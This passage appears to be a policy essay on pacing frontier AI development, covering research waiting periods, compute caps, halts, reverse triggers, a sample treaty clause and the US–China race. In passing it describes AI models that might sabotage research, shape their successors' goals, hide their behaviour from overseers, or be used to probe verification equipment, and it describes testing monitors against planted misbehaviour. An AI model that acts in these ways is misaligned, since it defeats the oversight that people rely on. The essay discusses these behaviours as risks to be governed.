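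The next step is to make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. They are still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

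The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. The effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If capabilities double every four months, a nine-month-old model is only about a fifth as capable as a new one, but if they double every three years, it is almost as capable. Someone who doesn't expect rapid acceleration would therefore give up little by agreeing to the wait.

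A long wait also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Companies would probably release new models to the public before using them for research, which would give everyone else more time to react. However, auditors would have the difficult task of deciding which uses of a model count as AI research.

### Capping research compute

A compute cap limits the share of its chips that a company may use to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they argue that governments should use the time to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are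 not very confident in any particular detail.

A large cut might cause a delay of only about a year, as a simple calculation separate from theirs shows. Their example company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities, so capping that share at 15 percent would reduce capabilities compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute triples each year, 15 percent of it will equal the original amount after 16 months. For a longer delay, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or slow the growth of total compute.

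*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling that took four months would take eight. The model leaves out the possibility that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion, so it may be too optimistic in the situation that most worries treaty supporters.

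The effect of a cap also depends on whether researchers can make up for the missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute 4.4-fold would then roughly halve the speed of progress if labour stayed the same. But AI researchers need chips too, and if all labour shrank by the same factor, progress would be 4.4 times slower. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80 percent, and that this strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

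*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two well-known models and estimates how much compute each took to develop. The analysis suggests that compute caps alone would probably not slow this kind of innovation much. A company under a cap would also have good reason to look first for improvements that need little compute to develop.

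A treaty that caps the compute used for capabilities research has to leave companies other uses for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies eventually use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share, so rivals could copy any improvements a company made by secretly using that share for capabilities research. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy training data made by other companies' AI, since either would let compute meant for customers be used for research.

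In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. In his model, taking it from serving customers early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under more optimistic assumptions. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator can delay any capability, so it can't show what a long slowdown would achieve.

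In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. A treaty could include both.

### Halting training

A halt is the most severe of these measures but also one of the easiest to define. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could still prepare data for later training runs and find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a halt as a stopgap until governments have a system that allows training to resume.

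*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that nobody can predict exactly when a halt would be most useful. If a halt comes too early, safety researchers have only weaker models to study, and everyone learns less about when the real danger will come. The paper recommends measures that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time or a variable-rate tax. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly fears that developers would halt and then resume in a worse position, but he adds that nobody has worked out what pacing means in practice.

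Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The plan's success would depend on whether China saw the pause as a sign of good faith or an opportunity to catch up.

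Governments could also set a ceiling on risk and let companies decide how to stay below it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 percent chance of AI takeover per company per month, as estimated by several outside assessors. With three companies, the total risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. The group calls this enormously high, but thinks even a 1 percent ceiling might be extremely difficult to meet. A risk ceiling would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But it would rely heavily on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for low estimates.

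### When would the limits end?

A reverse trigger is the evidence that allows governments to relax a limit. Without one, a country that wants to continue may refuse to sign, and one that signs may fear that its rivals will keep the limits in place for ever. Finke compares several possible conditions, and grades them partly like this:

| Condition | Does it reflect the real risk? | Can others verify it? | Does it respect sovereignty? |
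|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Governments have created a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium |
| A country cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. If the limits keep models weak, a year without incidents is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately.

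Governments most want to know about progress in safety, but it is easy to declare too early. Finke describes a system that paid testers had attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output, but none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted its limits after the first result would have lifted them too early.

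Because nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke would impose the limits for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions in the meantime. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Because the limits expire after five years by default, a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. It would be safer to keep the limits in force until the parties agreed on how to lift them, as with the Iran sanctions. Fewer governments would sign such a treaty, but a right to withdraw might persuade some of the reluctant ones.

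Pachocki's proposal works more like this. Its reverse trigger is better monitoring, which would suit a compute cap or a halt just as well as a limit on log-perplexity.

### A model clause

A hypothetical treaty between the United States, China and the European Union might combine these ideas. Each party would appoint three of the nine assessors.

1. Every month, the assessors give each frontier company's most capable system, released or not, 100 research tasks that it has not seen before.
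2. If any system completes 15 tasks, all frontier companies report their use of compute every two weeks.
3. If any system completes 25, no frontier company may use a new model for AI research until 90 days after training ends, or spend more than 15 percent of its compute on capabilities research.
4. If any system completes 40, and does so again within 14 days on new tasks, all frontier companies stop training more capable models.
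5. Each measure starts seven days after the result. A party may ask for one retest. The measure applies in the meantime, and ends if the average of all the results is below the threshold.
6. A company that refuses a test or hides a system must stop training immediately.
7. The parties relax a measure when companies' monitors catch 95 percent of the misbehaviour that the assessors plant, and seven assessors agree that it is safe.
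8. A party that does not apply a measure loses access to the other parties' markets for chips and AI services. A party may leave on four months' notice and remains bound until then.

Suppose again that the danger begins at 80 tasks and scores double every four months. At worst, a system reaches 40 just after a monthly test. The next monthly test comes 30 days later, the second test takes up to 14 days more, and the halt starts seven days after that. That leaves about ten weeks before the system would have reached 80, or longer if the cap has already slowed its progress.

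### A false alarm

A system that would complete 33 tasks on average could complete 40 or more by luck. If its results on different tasks are independent, this will happen in about 8 percent of tests. The chance of it happening twice in a row is less than 1 percent, so the second test prevents most accidental halts, though it also delays some warranted ones.

A single test can trigger the cap, so false alarms are more common. A system that would complete 22 tasks on average has roughly a one in four chance of reaching 25. If it scores 26 and then 22 on the retest, the average is 24 and the cap ends. The companies lose a few weeks of research but probably earn some extra money from customers. At the assumed rate of progress, the system would have averaged 25 about three weeks later, so the error is mostly that the cap started too early.

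A retest can't help if the tasks are a poor guide to danger. Because the treaty would set the threshold before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins, a system might complete 40 tasks and still be quite safe. The companies would then have to wait for the reverse trigger, which could take months.

### A hidden crossing

Now suppose a company trains its best system on chips the assessors don't know about and gives them an older one to test. The monthly score stays at 24, and nothing happens. Point 6's threat of an immediate halt may deter some companies, but only if they expect the assessors to find out.

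If the hidden system had just reached 25 and the assessors took three months to find it, the system could have reached 42 by then. The company would have missed the cap and passed the threshold for a halt. Lower thresholds would help, and so would a chip register like the one in the MIRI draft.

Late in an intelligence explosion, even quick detection might not be enough. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a plan in which governments would destroy a cheater's data centres. If detecting the violation took several days, the cheater might have finished the intelligence explosion by then, or might copy its models and methods elsewhere in time to win the next race. Forethought also worries that a cheater could use millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the verification equipment, and suggests that AI systems everywhere refuse such work. The clause can handle thresholds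 crossed in secret only while progress is slow enough for people to react.

### A disputed measurement

Finally, suppose that an American system completes 43 tasks on the first test and 41 on the second. The US government objects that the tasks measure programming skill and are weak evidence of the ability to do real research. It may be right, but it agreed to the tasks in advance. It can ask for a retest, but the system would have to score 35 or less to bring the three-test average below 40. The halt applies in the meantime, so the United States gains nothing by prolonging the argument.

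The vote in point 7 could cause more trouble. Seven of the nine assessors must agree to lift a measure, so at least one from each party has to consent. A party that blocked the vote would also keep its own companies under the halt, which should discourage a party with strong companies from doing so. A party that was far behind would lose much less and might be willing to prolong the halt.

The United States could also ignore the result. American companies would then lose European customers, but not Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Europe could withhold the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes, which are needed to produce the most advanced chips. This would eventually hurt the United States, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. A president who believed the country was about to win the race might accept these losses.

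If the United States gave notice instead, the halt would last at least four more months, which China would probably use to prepare its own companies to restart. Both countries would then resume with systems one doubling away from the level they had feared.

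## Should binding limits wait for a trigger at all?

A treaty with triggers lets companies continue developing AI until a test result triggers binding limits. Some people think this relies too heavily on the test, and would impose the limits now. Others would agree on triggers now and apply the limits only once there is evidence to justify them. Sceptics would avoid binding limits, or build only the capacity to impose them, because slowing AI down has definite drawbacks and experts dispute the danger.

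### The case for binding now

A trigger helps only if a warning comes early enough to act on before the disaster. The AI Futures Project points out that judging safety after the fact doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. Systems that hide what they are doing might give no warning, and people have been slow to notice accelerations even when there was plenty of data.

MIRI's governance researchers compare four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025): an internationally agreed halt, a US government project that races for dominance, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider only the halt acceptably safe, and think it might have to last for decades. They want governments to build an "off switch" before the halt, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop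 dangerous AI work on demand. They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want the ability to call one.

Waiting may also make limits harder to impose. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues this against proposals to pause only once AI matches humans. By then, far more businesses and armies would depend on AI. This fits the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes more widely used. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require its companies to slow down today, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

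Lifland adds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not the one or two that Amodei hopes for. But this supports a long halt more than an early one, since a halt that started on a trigger could last just as long if it started in time. The AI Futures Project's own analysis also gives a reason not to start too early. A fixed cap on research compute gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the systems are more dangerous and can help with safety research.

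Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes that fear seriously, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding. Wolajacy also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

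A halt to AI development could be temporary or lasting, and there are precedents for both. Biologists voluntarily stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them under safety rules the next year. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is still in force. AI seems closer to gene-splicing because companies and users would keep asking for better models, though investors might well take years to return.

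### Would slowing down in 2023 have helped?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks slowing down then "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. Trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

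Waiting has some merit because some safety research needs models that don't exist yet. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and worked mostly on theory and toy problems. Nobody could test monitors for a reasoning model's chain of thought before reasoning models existed. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a more general version of this argument among those against slowing AI: if safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI, the best plan may be to get as close as possible and then stop.

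Extra time has uses besides alignment experiments, however. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that adequate protection would need information security that could take years to build. Companies did not need stronger models to start building it, but Parrack wrote three years later, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that they were still not on track to keep out a determined state. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, would use a slowdown partly to build up independent auditors, give them practice and prepare for biological attacks. Governments could also have spent the time developing verification tools and drafting treaties.

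Amodei is therefore probably right about the experiments and too dismissive of the rest. Still, a slowdown would not have guaranteed any of this work, and most of it could have gone ahead without one. His argument also doesn't support waiting now, since he thinks researchers can finally use the time a slowdown would give them.

### The case for agreeing on triggers first

Karnofsky, who did much to promote if-then commitments, wrote in the same 2023 essay that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He was less sure that a partial pause, with some developers carrying on, would be good. He supported triggers based on his judgement of what other people would accept.

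That judgement still looks reasonable. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a pause. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, says he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. People like him would oppose a ban on large training runs but might support limits that apply only if progress becomes explosive. Wagman's list of agreed warning signs rests on a similar hope.

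A treaty with triggers needs nearly everything that a treaty with immediate limits needs, including judges, inspections and penalties, and the parties must also negotiate a threshold. They can put off slowing down, but they avoid little of the negotiation. The main advantage of triggers is that more governments might sign.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the situation has become so dangerous that a company should stop capabilities research on its own, without waiting for governments. He says this would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not think the situation was that dangerous, but was much less confident of this after learning of the Hugging Face attack.

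### The case against binding limits

The most substantial critics of pacing are Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They would put resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, at the centre of policy.

Narayanan, a computer scientist, offers software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster, but they still need human engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in AI research, where people will still do the work that is too vague to hand over as a task, and so will limit the speed of the whole process.

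METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest form of this view, though compatible with a human bottleneck further on. Narayanan also concedes that human control could break down if AI systems improved themselves with no people involved. He thinks this closed loop is a better target for regulation than training compute or a level of harm. A rule against closing the loop would bind companies without slowing anything they do today.

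Others distrust the companies' motives. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also suit the leading companies, which could use the time to deal with the backlogs that rapid model progress creates. A policy can be right even if it benefits its proposers, but this suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the thresholds.

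The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would prepare for pacing without committing to it. Its researchers want the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research would be severely risky, and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would move its chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. For now, they propose 23 measures that should be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. Among them are:

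- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body
- a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify what it is doing
- joint work with China on guidelines and verification, through the two countries' existing dialogue

They also fear that if nobody prepares and serious harm follows, panicked politicians might respond crudely, for example by banning new data centres, which would block AI's benefits along with its risks. Fist and Khan, who wrote a shorter version of the argument, think a counterproductive response may be the default in the most worrying scenarios.

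This is much like MIRI's off switch, even though the two groups disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. It's hard to think of a good reason not to do it. But somebody still has to decide when to use the switch, and a trigger would settle that in advance.

### How reliable would a trigger have to be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose society loses 2 units of benefit each year that binding limits are in force. Without limits, there is a 5 percent chance each year that AI crosses a dangerous threshold while nobody is prepared, causing a loss of 100 units. Suppose also that limits prevent this entire loss if they are in force in time.

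| Policy | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bind now | 2 |
| Wait, with no trigger | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Wait, with a trigger that works 80% of the time | 20% × 5 = 1 |

Waiting without a trigger is the worst choice, and a good trigger is the best. The two sensible policies break even when the trigger works 60 percent of the time, because it then misses 40 percent of an expected loss of 5, which is 2. In general,

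break-even reliability = 1 − (yearly cost of limits / yearly expected loss without them)

People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about triggers too:

| Yearly chance of an unprepared crossing | Reliability the trigger needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | None, because waiting costs only 1 a year anyway |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |

A sceptic's estimate could fall in the top row and a MIRI researcher's below the bottom row, and both could have done the arithmetic correctly. If the chance started at 5 percent and doubled every year, a trigger that was 80 percent reliable would be better than binding in the first year, no better in the second and worse in the third.

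Even 60 percent reliability is hard to reach. Somebody has to notice in time that the threshold has been crossed, the judges have to confirm it, and governments have to obey. If each step succeeds 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, the trigger works about 61 percent of the time. The arms control record suggests that governments may obey less often than that 85 percent assumes.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

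- **False alarms.** If they cost an average of 0.5 a year, the trigger has to be 70 percent reliable to break even.
- **Leaky limits.** If limits prevent only half of the expected loss, whenever they start, binding now costs 4.5 a year, and a trigger that works 20 percent of the time is as good.
- **The cost of limits after a trigger.** Waiting postpones this cost but doesn't always avoid it.
- **Extinction.** Nobody can average a loss over many years if the first one is the last. A cautious person would want a more reliable trigger than the formula gives.
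- **Politics.** Governments may not be willing to bind now. The alternative to a trigger is then waiting without one, and even a poor trigger is an improvement.

I don't give the last point the most weight, because negotiating a trigger takes time that governments could use to work on limits, and a bad trigger can change how companies and governments behave.

### Three ways a trigger could backfire

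Companies may race towards the threshold, because a halt would lock in their relative positions and each has a reason to be ahead when it comes. Some might also game the measurement, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. But companies are already racing, so the trigger does harm only to the extent that it speeds them up. In the invented example, an 80 percent reliable trigger remains better than binding now unless the extra racing doubles the yearly chance of an unprepared crossing to 10 percent. Tightening limits in several steps reduces the incentive to race, because there is no single threshold to rush towards.

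A threshold can also become an excuse for doing nothing until it is reached, as the famine threshold arguably did for donors in Somalia. A government that would not have acted anyway loses nothing by adopting one, but if it was about to pass a law on security or audits, a distant threshold could give opponents a reason to delay. Applying such basic duties from the start, without a trigger, avoids this problem.

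False alarms reduce trust, as the WHO found after swine flu. Suppose a trigger works 80 percent of the time at first, and each false alarm makes governments a tenth less likely to comply the next time. After three false alarms it works only 58 percent of the time, and binding limits from the start would have been better. But if several years pass under immediate limits without any sign of danger, voters may decide that the limits were pointless and be less willing to accept them later, when they are needed. With a trigger, the parties can at least say in advance how many false alarms they expect.

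### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). In Washington, this is probably the most influential objection to binding limits. It also applies to limits that wait for a trigger, once the trigger takes effect.

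Parrack, writing for Forethought, replies that the American lead is only a few months in models but several years in compute. Parrack puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one and growing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one.

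Parrack makes three points about what this advantage could buy:

1. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.
2. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.
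3. Slowing down might cost less speed than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already cost OpenAI weeks or months.

The third point is plausible for a mild slowdown but not for a severe one. The first is easier to test with the 15 percent cap on research compute that Dean and Larsen proposed. That cap would cut their example company's research compute by a factor of 4.4. If both laboratories had been devoting the same share of compute to research, the American one would have about 0.8 times as much research compute as its Chinese rival after the cut. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so the American laboratory would move at about 89 percent of its rival's speed. At that rate, a lead equal to six months of the rival's work would last about four and a half years.

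This calculation assumes that Chinese companies stay separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues against comparing national totals, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. China probably has enough to match a training cluster of about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grow several times larger. If it combined three equal laboratories, and the same square-root rule applied, the six-month lead would last only about seven months. Pooling could become harder by 2030, when CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips if current trends continue. But 100,000 H100s could have trained most of 2026's Claude models in about a month or less each.

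Theft could end the lead sooner than either calculation suggests. Chinese companies can copy American progress by stealing models or methods, or by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Racing ahead gives them more to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an American slowdown to slow China too, and Parrack would use the time to improve security.

The United States has enough of a compute advantage to slow down moderately for a year or so, and perhaps much longer if China doesn't pool its chips and the laboratories become harder to steal from, but not enough to halt indefinitely on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei similarly thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls.

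Those controls complicate the diplomacy. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times see American supporters and opponents of a slowdown as both aiming to contain China. A pause meant to show good faith will be less convincing if it comes with new export restrictions. Yet without the restrictions, the United States would have less time to negotiate before its lead ran out. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers the international side of restraint the hardest part, but warns against assuming that political will is fixed, since it might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.
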